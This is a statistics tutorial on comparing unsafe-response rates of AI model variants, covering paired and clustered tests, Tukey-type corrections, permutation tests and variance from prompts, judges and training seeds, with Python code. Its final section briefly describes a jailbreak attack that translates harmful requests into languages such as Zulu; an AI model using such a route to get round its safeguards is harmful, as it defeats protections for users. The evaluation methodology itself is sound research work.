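| Pair | Observed gap (points) | Gap needed with pooling | Gap needed under Games–Howell | Fisher's exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two, with six unsafe variants | 2.0 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 0.039 |
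| Bottom two, with six safe variants | 5.0 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 0.07 |

In the first example, the required gap falls by more than half, though the winner's lead is still too small for an all-pairs method. In the second, the false significance disappears. This code reproduces the first row:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import fisher_exact, studentized_range
unsafe = np.array([5, 15, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100])
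n, k = 500, len(unsafe)
p = unsafe / n
a = p * (1 - p) / (n - 1)
nu = (a[0] + a[1])**2 * (n - 1) / (a[0]**2 + a[1]**2)
need = studentized_range.ppf(0.95, k, nu) * np.sqrt((a[0] + a[1]) / 2)
print(need, fisher_exact([[5, 495], [15, 485]])[1])
```

The evidence for giving each pair its own variances comes from simulation. Games and Howell (1976), in *Pairwise Multiple Comparison Procedures with Unequal N's and/or Variances*, compared three ways of testing all pairs. With unequal group sizes of six or more, only the statistic with separate variances controlled the family-wise error rate satisfactorily, and even its control was doubtful with groups as small as three. Much later, *An Updated Recommendation for Multiple Comparisons* tested the 18 pairwise procedures in SPSS, a statistics program. Only the four designed for violated assumptions controlled false positives adequately, and Games–Howell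 had slightly more power than the other three.

Games–Howell still has the problem at zero because it estimates each variance from the observed rate. A variant with no unsafe answers gets an estimated variance of zero, so all the estimated uncertainty in a comparison comes from the other variant. For just two variants, with 0 and 5 unsafe answers out of 500 each, the separate-variance test gives a p-value of about 0.025, but Fisher's exact test gives 0.06. With counts this low, a developer who wants to compare all pairs is better off applying Holm's correction to Fisher's p-values or using the intervals with imaginary answers.

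### Small evaluations

Expert-written safety tests are expensive and may have far fewer than 500 prompts. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the normal approximation, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), on small evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 100% and simulated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well even with few questions.

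"Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints" declines to name a sample size above which the CLT approximation is always reliable. When the rate of unsafe answers is near zero, the approximation can fail even with 500 prompts, and most of the rates simulated in the paper were far from zero. The expected number of unsafe answers is a better guide than the number of prompts to whether the approximation will hold.

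For two independently tested models, Bowyer and colleagues note that intervals based on Fisher's exact test are guaranteed to have at least their stated coverage at any sample size, but are too wide. They prefer a Bayesian analysis that assumes beforehand that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After x unsafe answers in n, the true rate then has a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1. For the variants with 5 and 15 unsafe answers, this gives a probability of about 99% that the first is safer, which is easier to explain than a p-value. However, few developers would believe beforehand that a safety-trained model is as likely to fail on half the prompts as on 1% of them. Bowyer and colleagues tested the method with assumptions that were mismatched in this way, and found that its intervals generally contained the true value at least as often as the usual intervals did.

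Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, looks for methods suited to evaluations with fewer than 100 items and also advises against bootstrap intervals. Arawjo's software, evalstats, chooses a method based on the type of score and the sample size, and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. A model that gives no unsafe answers on 15 prompts could still have a true unsafe-response rate of 18%.

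### Graded harm scores

Some judges grade how harmful an answer is, for example from 0 to 4, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Grades can carry more information, but their variance still depends on their average. If we rescale the grades to run from 0 to 1, the square of a grade is never larger than the grade. The average square is therefore at most the average grade, m, so the variance is at most m − m², or m(1 − m). A variant with a low average harm score must therefore have a low variance too, and pooling its variance with those of much worse variants causes the same problem as with yes-or-no verdicts.

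When answers are graded, variants can also have equal averages but unequal variances, which is the case Keselman and Toothaker simulated. Suppose one variant gives 20 answers out of 500 with a grade of 4, another gives 80 out of 500 with a grade of 1, and their other answers get 0. Both average 0.16, but the first variant's standard error is 0.035 and the second's is 0.016. Games–Howell can handle this difference. With hundreds of graded answers, its normal approximation is usually adequate unless nearly all the grades are zero.

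Arawjo prefers methods that don't assume normal scores, including tests based on ranks, because pass/fail verdicts and ratings on a short scale are rarely normal. Unlike tests of averages, rank tests use the order of the grades but not the distance between them. In the example, a rank test would give strong evidence that the variant with 20 answers at the maximum grade is safer, because more of its answers were harmless. A developer who cares mainly about severe harm might prefer the other variant. That developer could count only the answers graded 4, but the score would then be a rate again.

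## What changes when every variant answers the same prompts?

In the example of variants A to H, each variant answered its own 500 prompts. Developers more often give all the variants the same 500, so the scores are not independent. Some prompts draw unsafe answers from nearly every variant, and others draw them from none. If a benchmark happens to contain more of the first kind than usual, all eight unsafe-response rates rise together.

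Suppose A and B answer the same prompts, and both give unsafe answers to the same 37. A also fails on 23 prompts that B handles safely, and B fails on 33 that A handles safely, so the totals are still 60 and 70. Both handle the other 407 safely. Only the 56 prompts where they disagree help show which variant is safer. If A and B are equally safe, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, and 56 coin tosses split 33 to 23 or more unevenly about 23% of the time. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Its p-value of 0.23 is lower than the 0.40 from Fisher's test, which treats the two sets of answers as unrelated.

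Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general rule for two models that answer the same n questions:

variance of the difference = (variance of A's scores + variance of B's scores − 2 × their covariance) / n

The covariance is the correlation between the two sets of scores times their two standard deviations. If the variances are equal and the correlation is ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5, about what A and B have here, therefore halves it. (Miller's own illustration puts the saving at one third for this correlation, but the formula gives one half.)

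### Why the range test still works

With more than two variants, the simplest case is compound symmetry, in which all the variants' scores have the same variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ. Each variant's mean is then the sum of a part shared by all variants, which reflects the difficulty of the prompts, and a part that is independent across variants. The shared part has variance ρσ²/n, and the independent part has variance (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

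Adding the same number to every mean leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the range depends only on the independent parts of the means. The null distribution derived for independent means therefore still applies, with σ√(1 − ρ) in place of σ. The correlations between gaps don't change either. According to *Dunnett's and Tukey's procedures under mixed model covariance structures*, the gaps for two pairs with no variant in common are uncorrelated when the means are independent, and remain so under compound symmetry for any ρ.

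The developer also needs an estimate of the smaller standard deviation. It comes from a table with one row per prompt and one column per variant. For each score, the residual is

score − average for the prompt − average for the variant + overall average

The residual mean square is the sum of the squared residuals divided by (n − 1)(k − 1), which is the number of residuals that can vary freely when every row and column of residuals must add up to zero. CBU statistics Wiki's *Manual computation for pairwise comparisons involving three or more groups* uses the same quantity in Tukey's test. The test is exact for normal scores with compound symmetry.

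The residual mean square equals the average variance of the variants' scores minus the average covariance between them. *The assumption of sphericity in repeated-measures designs* (Lane, 2016) gives an example with three treatments, each with a variance of 10, and a covariance of 6 between each pair. The residual mean square is 10 − 6 = 4, and the variance of the difference between any two treatments' scores is twice that, 8.

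In the eight-variant example, the average variance was 0.1308. With a correlation of 0.5, the residual mean square is about 0.0654. The standard error is then √(0.0654/500), or 1.14 points, with 499 × 7 = 3,493 degrees of freedom.

| | Separate prompts | Same prompts, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error used in comparisons (points) | 1.62 | 1.14 |
| q for the gap between A and H | 4.82 | 6.82 |
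| Honestly significant difference (points) | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| Significant pairs | 1 | 4 |
| Variants that MCB keeps on the shortlist | A to G | A to E |
| Lead the winner needs over the runner-up (points) | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| p-value for the winner against the runner-up | 0.38 | 0.22 |

The three newly significant pairs are B and H, C and H, and A and G. But A's 2.0-point lead over B is still too small to show that A is the safest. A lead of that size would be enough with about 1,250 shared prompts, compared with 2,500 separate ones. Gutmann and Maymin's test remains valid with shared prompts, because the shared part of the scores affects neither the ranking nor the lead.

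The smaller standard error applies only to comparisons between variants. The estimate of A's own unsafe-response rate is no more precise than before, because unusually easy prompts would make every variant look too safe.

Ignoring the pairing makes the test much too strict. With a correlation of 0.5, the old threshold of 6.9 points would produce a false positive in only about 0.05% of evaluations of eight equally safe variants, instead of 5%. For Niloy and Rahaman's seven models, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair would lower the threshold from 11.4 to about 8.1 points, and four of the five pairs that stopped being significant after the correction would be significant again.

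This function returns the standard error and the HSD for a table of scores:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import studentized_range
def paired_hsd(X):   # one row per prompt, one column per variant
    n, k = X.shape
    r = X - X.mean(axis=1, keepdims=True) - X.mean(axis=0) + X.mean()
    nu = (n - 1) * (k - 1)
    se = np.sqrt((r**2).sum() / nu / n)
    return se, studentized_range.ppf(0.95, k, nu) * se
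```

### Checkpoints that resemble their neighbours

Field (1998) explains in *A Bluffer's Guide to ... Sphericity* that the test doesn't require compound symmetry, only a weaker condition called sphericity. Sphericity holds when the difference between two variants' scores has the same variance for every pair. Yes-or-no scores make this condition harder to meet, because their variance depends on the unsafe-response rate. Checkpoints from one training run make it harder still, because neighbouring checkpoints usually fail on more of the same prompts than distant ones do.

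Suppose the eight variants are successive checkpoints with equal variances. The correlation is 0.7 between neighbours and falls by 0.1 with each further step, reaching 0.1 between the first and last checkpoints. The average over all 28 pairs is still 0.5, and the pooled analysis still gives an HSD of 4.9 points.

| Distance between checkpoints | Correlation | True standard error of the gap (points) | Gap needed using that error (points) | Chance that an equal pair exceeds 4.9 points |
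|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.25 | 3.8 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.62 | 4.9 | 0.24% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.91 | 5.8 | 1.0% |
| 7 | 0.1 | 2.17 | 6.6 | 2.4% |

The pooled standard error is too small for comparing distant checkpoints and too large for comparing neighbouring ones. A comparison of the first and last checkpoints is therefore ten times as likely to give a false positive as it should be, and a real difference between neighbours is easy to miss. More prompts don't solve this, because all the standard errors shrink in the same proportion.

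Psychologists face this problem when they test the same people under several conditions. Maxwell (1980), in *Pairwise Multiple Comparisons in Repeated Measures Designs*, compared five methods in simulations and found that Tukey's test with a pooled error term gave too many false positives when sphericity failed. Maxwell recommended a Bonferroni correction with a separate error term for each pair.

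Field reports that giving each pair its own error term but keeping Tukey's critical value led to slightly too many false positives as the number of conditions grew, even with only n − 1 degrees of freedom. With (n − 1)(k − 1) degrees of freedom, the false positive rate was unacceptably high. A multivariate method was "too conservative for practical use", while Bonferroni was slightly conservative but reliable throughout. The pooled Tukey test had the most power with eight subjects, but its advantage was much smaller with 15.

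Those samples are tiny compared with a benchmark. With 500 prompts and eight variants, the critical q is 4.30 for 499 degrees of freedom and 4.29 for 3,493, so the choice of degrees of freedom hardly matters. A separate error term for each pair is still useful. Howell, in *Multiple Comparisons with Repeated Measures*, recommends running an ordinary paired t-test on each pair and comparing t with the critical q divided by √2. For eight variants, that threshold is 3.03.

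The Bonferroni threshold for 28 pairs is 3.12, only slightly stricter than Tukey's, and its guarantee holds for any pattern of correlations. OnlineStatBook's *Pairwise Comparisons (Correlated Observations)* describes Bonferroni-corrected paired tests as standard practice, because Tukey's assumption of equal variances is unlikely to hold for correlated scores.

Statistical programs also offer corrections, such as Greenhouse–Geisser, that reduce the F test's degrees of freedom when sphericity fails. Howell warns that a correction factor computed from all the data doesn't suit comparisons that use only part of it. A mixed model (a regression with random effects) can instead estimate a separate variance for each variant and a separate correlation for each pair. Haverkamp and Beauducel consider this approach suitable for large samples (*Violation of the sphericity assumption and its effect on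 Type-I error rates*, 2017).

#### A runner-up that is nearly a copy of the winner

Unequal correlations can also make the simple test of the winner against the runner-up misleading. Suppose the winner gives unsafe answers to 40 of 500 prompts. The runner-up, a neighbouring checkpoint, fails on the same 40 prompts and ten more. All ten disagreements favour the winner, so McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.002. A third variant, from another training run, gives 51 unsafe answers, and its failures are unrelated to the winner's. Testing the winner against it gives a p-value of about 0.23, so the third variant could easily be the safest of the three, even though the winner is clearly safer than the runner-up.

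Whatever the pattern of correlations, it is safe to compare the winner with every rival using a one-sided paired test and call it the safest only if every p-value is below 0.05/k. To see why, let b be a variant with the lowest true rate. A false claim can occur only if one of the other k − 1 variants significantly beats b, or if b significantly beats an equally safe variant. Each of these k errors has a probability of at most 0.05/k, so the probability of a false claim is at most 5%. With two variants, this rule is the ordinary two-sided test. With eight, and a correlation of 0.5 between the winner and each rival, the winner would need a lead of about 4.0 points instead of 3.2.

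### Clusters of related prompts

Many benchmarks contain groups of related prompts, such as one harmful request in five phrasings. A variant that refuses the first phrasing will probably refuse the others, so 500 such prompts provide less information than 500 unrelated ones. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which treats the groups as independent but not the prompts within them:

SE = (1/n) × √[sum over clusters of (sum of the deviations within the cluster)²]

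A deviation is a prompt's score minus the average score. If the deviations within a cluster are unrelated, they partly cancel before squaring, and the result is close to the usual standard error. If they all have the same sign, they add up and the standard error grows.

Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44, a ratio of about three. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage.

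To compare two variants, the developer applies the same formula to the difference between their scores on each prompt. If a request is hard for all the variants in every phrasing, its difficulty cancels out. Clustering still matters if one variant has learned to refuse a request however it is phrased and another hasn't. With m prompts in each cluster and a correlation r between the differences within a cluster, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. For five phrasings and r = 0.3, the factor is 2.2, which makes the standard error about 1.5 times as large. The HSD in the shared-prompt example would rise from 4.9 to 7.3 points, leaving only A and H significantly different, and the winner would need a lead of 4.7 points.

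When the clusters are all the same size, the developer can get the same protection by averaging each variant's scores within every cluster and treating each cluster as one row of the table. A hundred requests, each in five phrasings, would then count as 100 rows, with 99 × 7 = 693 degrees of freedom.

### Shuffling the labels

The randomised Tukey HSD test replaces the normal-theory distribution of the range with one built from the benchmark scores themselves. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons*, give the algorithm and credit it to Carterette (2012), in *Multiple testing in statistical analysis of systems-based information retrieval experiments*. Applied to model variants, it works as follows:

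1. Put the scores in a table with one row per prompt and one column per variant.
2. Within each row, shuffle the scores at random among the variants.
3. Calculate the average of each column and record the highest average minus the lowest.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times. Otero and colleagues used 100,000 repetitions.
5. For each pair of variants, the p-value is the share of shuffles in which the recorded range was at least as large as the pair's observed gap.

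If six of the eight variants answer a prompt safely, then every shuffle of that prompt still has six safe answers and two unsafe ones. Hard prompts stay hard and easy ones stay easy, which is how the test accounts for the shared prompts. In Python:

```python
import numpy as np
def randomised_tukey(X, runs=10_000, seed=0):
    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    means = X.mean(axis=0)
    gaps = np.abs(means[:, None] - means)
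    count = np.ones_like(gaps)
    for _ in range(runs):
        m = rng.permuted(X, axis=1).mean(axis=0)
        count += (m.max() - m.min()) >= gaps - 1e-12
    return count / (runs + 1)
```

Starting the count at one treats the observed data as one of the shuffles, so no p-value can be zero. If the prompts come in clusters, the developer should apply the same shuffle to every prompt in a cluster.

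The test doesn't assume normal scores, but its null hypothesis requires more than equal true rates. It also requires that swapping the variants' labels on any prompt wouldn't change the probability of the results. Equally safe checkpoints violate this if neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other more than distant ones do. Shuffling gives every pair the same average resemblance, so the threshold is again too low for distant pairs.

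The p-values for individual pairs are also limited because they come from shuffling all the variants together, which counts real differences as noise. If seven variants each have a rate of 15% and a correlation of 0.5 with each other, adding a broken one with a rate of 60% makes the required gap roughly 14% larger than it would be using the residual mean square. Shuffling also doesn't fix the opposite problem, in which many very safe variants make the threshold too low for comparing two noisy, unsafe ones.

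#### Tests on search systems

Otero and colleagues tested the algorithm on document search systems, where the shared items are search topics instead of prompts. They fitted statistical models to 129 sets of search results on 50 topics, then used the models to simulate groups of three, five or ten equally good systems. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of the 129 sets. The randomised Tukey test was the only method whose family-wise error rate matched the intended 5% at every number of topics. Most of the other corrected methods were too strict.

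Tukey's test after an ordinary analysis of variance was an exception, with very high error rates when comparing a few systems on 50 topics. This is surprising because equally good systems simulated from one model should satisfy compound symmetry.

When the simulated systems all differed, the randomised Tukey test rarely detected every difference, and with five or ten systems it almost never did. This is a demanding measure of power, because ten systems form 45 pairs and missing even the closest pair counts as a failure. But the test also did badly on a more lenient measure. Otero and colleagues took 35 real search systems with scores on 687 topics and treated 590 of the 595 pairs as truly different. They then drew smaller sets of topics 2,000 times and counted the share of those differences that each method detected. With more than 50 topics, the randomised Tukey test detected the smallest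 share.

They recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which had the most power of the corrected methods. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false claims among the differences declared significant. When all the systems are equal, any claim of a difference is false, so this is the same as limiting the family-wise error rate. The simulations measured errors only in that case. When some variants really differ, the correction allows more false claims in return for more true ones. That may suit a developer screening dozens of training changes, but it's too lenient for announcing that one variant is safer than another.

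Uncorrected tests are even worse. *Uncontextualized significance considered dangerous* (Ferro and Sanderson, 2024) calls multiple-testing corrections critical for retrieval experiments. Otero and colleagues cite Ferro and Sanderson's estimate that 40% to 50% of uncorrected significance tests in the field are likely false positives.

### Rank tests and the bootstrap

The Friedman test is another common choice for shared prompts. It ranks the variants on each prompt, averages the ranks, and tests whether the averages are equal. Nemenyi's follow-up then applies the studentized range to the average ranks. Two variants differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than

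q* × √[k(k + 1)/(12n)]

For eight variants and 500 prompts, this is 4.29 × √0.012, or 0.47 ranks.

The formula assumes no ties, but with yes-or-no scores nearly all the ranks are tied. If six variants answer a prompt safely and two don't, the six share an average rank of 3.5 and the other two share 7.5. A safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt differ by k/2 ranks, here four, however many variants fail. The formula's required gap of 0.47 in average rank therefore corresponds to 11.7 points in the unsafe-response rate, more than twice the 4.9 points required using the residual mean square. With the 11.7-point threshold, even A and H would not differ significantly.

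The Nemenyi test is more useful for comparing variants across many benchmarks with different scales, where each benchmark is one row and ties are rare. Even then, the gap in average rank between two variants can depend on which other variants are included, because a third variant that scores between them widens the gap.

A bootstrap maximum test keeps the scores as they are and estimates the correlations from the data:

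1. Calculate the observed gap for every pair and its paired standard error.
2. Draw n prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the variants' answers to each prompt together.
3. For every pair, subtract the observed gap from the resampled gap and divide by the standard error in the resampled data. Record the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat many times. The value that 5% of the results exceed is the critical value for all the pairs.

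With eight variants, many prompts and compound symmetry, the critical value should be close to 3.03, the same as Tukey's. When the correlations are unequal, both the standard errors and the critical value adapt to the data. If the prompts are clustered, the developer draws whole clusters instead of single prompts. The main weakness is at very low rates, where two variants may have the same outcome on every prompt, making the standard error of their difference zero. McNemar's exact test with Holm's correction is safer in that case.

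### Six models on MMLU-Pro

Mandujano Reyes tested the effects of pairing and correction on simulated and real data. In the simulation, four equally good models answered the same 400 questions, and the underlying difficulty of the questions had a correlation of 0.5 between any two models. Over 2,000 repetitions, uncorrected tests of the six pairs had a family-wise error rate of 0.192. The rate was 0.042 with the Bonferroni correction and 0.052 with the analysis of variance.

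The uncorrected rate is close to the 20% given earlier for four equal variants. Six independent tests would give 26.5%. Mandujano Reyes attributes the difference partly to the correlation of 0.5, but a correlation shared equally by all the models cancels out of every comparison.

The real data come from the six-model comparison described earlier, in which open models with about seven billion parameters each answered 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subjects. Accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly in uncorrected paired tests, and three still did after a Bonferroni or Holm correction.

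Pairing changes the result of the studentized range test, although uncorrected tests found five significant pairs with or without it. The residual mean square was 0.1265, so the standard error is √(0.1265/1,497), or 0.92 points. The gap between the best and worst models was 5.34 points, so q = 5.8, compared with a critical value of 4.03. The HSD is 3.7 points, which gives the same three significant pairs as before. Ignoring the shared questions would raise the standard error to 1.14 points. That would lower q to 4.7 and raise the HSD to 4.6 points, so only one pair would be significant.

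The paired standard errors also show that compound symmetry does not hold in practice. The smallest, 1.13 points, is for the difference between Yi-6B and its own chat version. The largest, 1.40, is for the difference between Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-v0.1, which come from different developers. The pooled figure of 1.30 is too large for the first pair and too small for the second. Tukey's p-value for Qwen and Mistral was 0.053 with the pooled standard error, but would be about 0.09 with the pair's own.

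Mandujano Reyes reports a Friedman statistic of 22.2 as a check on the analysis of variance. The F statistic was 4.45 with 5 degrees of freedom, and 5 × 4.45 is also about 22. The Friedman test doesn't independently confirm the analysis of variance, because ranking right-or-wrong answers only rescales them within each question.

The study also fitted a mixed model, first with a random effect for each subject but none for each question. The standard error for a difference was 1.57 points, close to the unpaired value, because this version didn't account for how hard each question was. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 1.30. Both effects are the same for all six language models, so they cancel from every comparison. The mixed model therefore doesn't account for one language model being unusually good at law and another at physics, which Miller's clustered error for paired differences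 would capture. This omission matters for a claim about new subjects, but not for one about the same 14 subjects in the same proportions.

None of the analyses identifies a best model. Mistral-7B-v0.1 led the runner-up, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, by 1.34 points with a standard error of 1.29 (p = 0.30). With the pooled error, it would have needed a lead of about 2.5 points to be identified as the best. The MCB margin for six models is about 2.9 points, so the shortlist consists of the two Mistral models and Yi-6B-Chat, which was 2.0 points behind the leader.

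## Which sources of randomness belong in the standard error?

The size of the standard error depends on what changes between repeats of an evaluation. A repeat could use new prompts, new answers to the same prompts, new verdicts from the judge, or a newly trained model. If the developer's standard error leaves out one of these, the test can't support a claim that depends on it. For example, a developer who trains each model only once can show that one checkpoint is safer than another, but not that the safer checkpoint's training recipe generally produces safer models.

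### The parts of the variance

Suppose the developer trains m models with the same recipe, changing only the training seed (the random starting point and data order). Each model gives K answers to each of n independent prompts. The variance of the recipe's average unsafe-response rate is then

T/m + P/n + I/(mn) + A/(mnK)

| Part | What varies | Shrinks with more prompts | Shrinks with more answers per prompt | Shrinks with more training runs |
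|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | The true rate, from one training run to another | No | No | Yes |
| P | The difficulty of prompts for all the recipe's models | Yes | No | No |
| I | Which prompts are unusually hard for one run | Yes | No | Yes |
| A | One model's answers to one prompt, and the judge's verdicts on them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the judge sometimes gives different verdicts on the same answer, that randomness is part of A and averages out. A consistent tendency to misjudge a model's answers is a bias, which the formula does not include.

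For a claim about one existing checkpoint, T drops out because the checkpoint stays the same in every repeat. The variance is then (P + I + A/K)/n, which is Miller's formula with the variance between prompts split into P and I. For yes-or-no scores and one answer per prompt, P + I + A equals p(1 − p). The usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), therefore covers the choice of prompts, the randomness of the answers and the judge's random errors, but not the training seed or the judge's bias.

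Extra answers per prompt reduce only A. Suppose a checkpoint always fails on 5% of prompts, fails half the time on another 20%, and never fails on the rest. Its failure rate is 15%, and its variance of 0.1275 consists of 0.0775 between prompts and 0.05 between answers to the same prompt. With 5,000 prompts, going from one answer per prompt to five would lower the standard error from 0.50 to 0.42 percentage points, and no number of answers could lower it below 0.39. More answers help more when variants share prompts, because A then makes up a larger share of the remaining variance.

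Repeating an evaluation on the same prompts shows only how much a model's answers to those prompts vary. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from having a limited sample of questions. The variation between repeated runs in *From Detection to Refusal* therefore leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of its 100 prompts.

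Miller advises against removing A by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Lowering it changes the behaviour being measured and can turn variance between answers to the same prompt into variance between prompts. For example, a model that fails on a prompt 60% of the time at normal temperature may fail every time at temperature zero, and sampling more answers per prompt can't reduce the variance between prompts.

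Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the randomness. *The Instability of Safety* tested four models on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt five times at each temperature. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% of prompts got different verdicts across the five runs, depending on the model. At temperature 1.0, the range was 13% to 24%. The judge caused at least 9 of one model's 81 changes at temperature zero. A benchmark score is steadier than these figures suggest, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel.

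### What "prompts like these" covers

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on the same 363 adversarial scenarios in English and Spanish, with and without images, and had people rate how harmful the answers were. The standard deviation between prompts was 1.80 on the log-odds scale, so a prompt one standard deviation worse than average multiplied the odds of a more harmful rating by about six. The standard deviation between the four models, calculated from the published odds ratios, was only about 1.1, so prompts explained more of the variance than models did.

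Giving the models the same prompts doesn't remove all of this variance, because some kinds of prompt are harder for one model than for another. In English, Pixtral Large gave harmful answers more often than Qwen Omni (50.5% against 31.2%). In Spanish, Qwen Omni gave them slightly more often (35.6% against 32.0%), although different people rated the Spanish answers.

The order can also reverse when the developer translates the benchmark. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested open models on 200 English requests. Olmo-3.1-32B gave no unsafe answers and Llama-3.3-70B gave 13.0%, a highly significant difference. On translated variants of the requests in dozens of languages, Olmo's rate was 13.7% and Llama's was 5.3%. Testing thousands more English prompts would have made the English result more certain but would not have revealed the reversal.

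### A safer checkpoint or a safer recipe?

Suppose a developer compares four training recipes on 5,000 prompts, and the unsafe-response rates are all near 15%. With one model per recipe, the standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85/5,000), or 0.50 percentage points. If the developer instead trains five models per recipe, and the rates within a recipe have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of a recipe's average is 2/√5, or 0.89 points. Each model now counts as a single observation, so ν is 4 × (5 − 1) = 16.

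| | "This checkpoint is safer on prompts like these" | "This recipe yields safer models" |
|---|---|---|
| Models per recipe | 1 | 5 |
| Standard error (points) | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Degrees of freedom | 19,996 | 16 |
| Critical q | 3.63 | 4.05 |
| Honestly significant difference (points) | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| p-value for a gap of 2.5 points between highest and lowest | 0.003 | 0.24 |

A gap of 2.5 points therefore supports the claim about checkpoints but not the claim about recipes. The checkpoint claim is the relevant one for a release, because users deal with one checkpoint. The recipe claim matters if the developer will reuse the recipe or publish it as a safety method.

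Adding prompts would barely help with the second claim. Variances add, so removing all the noise from prompts and answers would lower the standard deviation between models only from 2.0 to about 1.94 points. The developer would need ten models per recipe to bring the required gap below 2.5 points. With two models per recipe, the required gap would be about 8 points, because a noise estimate with four degrees of freedom is very unreliable.

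A common mistake is to pool the answers of a recipe's five models and treat them as 25,000 independent scores. The standard error would then appear to be 0.23 points and the HSD 0.8 points. The gap between the highest and lowest scores of four equally good recipes would exceed that threshold about nine times in ten.

### How much training runs differ

The best measurements for safety come from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took models pretrained on 25 collections of text, with three pretraining seeds per collection. They then gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which made 150 models. Each of these answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get past its safeguards) 20 times.

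The choice of text explained 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse. The pretraining run explained 32% and the seed of the later safety training 19%, so about half the variance came from training randomness. These shares are imprecise. The 95% interval for the share explained by the choice of text is 12% to 70%.

Despite the huge number of answers, a single model's score had a standard error of 3.44 points as an estimate of the average for its collection of text. These averages had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points across collections. Comparing two collections using one model from each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models from each. Averaging three pretraining runs lowered the standard error to 1.99 points. With four such collections and three runs each, the gap between two collections would still need to be about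 9 points to be significant under Tukey's method.

A developer who repeats only the safety training would miss the larger part of this randomness. That is acceptable for a claim about safety training on one particular base model, but not for a claim about the whole recipe. Reusing the pretraining seed doesn't make the runs equivalent. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed on different hardware and software. This changed which prompts the resulting models failed on nearly as much as a new seed did. The models in the main comparison had only one billion parameters, so the size of these effects in larger models is uncertain.

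Fine-tuning a finished model on harmless data can also give results that vary with the random seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. The share of requests that one small Llama model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%, depending on the seed. Five values with a range of 9 points suggest a standard deviation of about 4 points. This overstates the typical spread, because the range was the widest among many combinations of model, data and training length.

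Seed noise can also be small. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on data with different shares of unsafe images. A quarter of the way through training, two seeds of the same recipe differed by almost 5 points in their rates of unsafe images. By the end, they differed by at most 0.4 points. In a separate experiment with five seeds, the differences were much larger for the model trained on no unsafe images, with averages from 14.5% to 19.3%. But the first row and first column of that experiment's published results are identical, which suggests an error, so the two-seed comparison is better evidence.

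Retraining takes a lot of compute, so developers would like a way to estimate seed noise with less. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 small language models, ten with different random starting points and ten with different data orders. Benchmark scores that varied more between the last checkpoints of one run also varied more between starting points (R² = 0.82) and data orders (R² = 0.86). Their signal-to-noise ratio, which closely resembles q, divides the gap between the best and worst models by the standard deviation of one run's last checkpoints, after scaling both by average scores.

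Heineman and colleagues studied capability benchmarks rather than safety benchmarks, and noise across late checkpoints can correlate strongly with noise across training runs without being equally large. In *No Safe Dose*, the unsafe rates of eight late checkpoints from one run stayed within a range of 0.9 points, but a developer can't infer from that where a second run would have settled. Late checkpoints can show which benchmarks are noisy, but a claim about a training recipe still needs several runs.

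A few runs are enough if the difference is large. *DACE* (2026) trained models with two safety methods, using three seeds for each. The main safety differences were roughly 10 to 100 times the standard deviation between seeds. With three runs per method, a difference needs to be only about 2.3 times the pooled standard deviation to be significant. *DACE* treats the much smaller differences in following harmless instructions as seed noise.

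### Why judge errors don't average out

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of attacking three models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its average success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language-model judge. The attack ranked first of the eight under the first two scoring methods and last under the third. Many of the answers had no refusal phrase because the model had only translated the request back into English.

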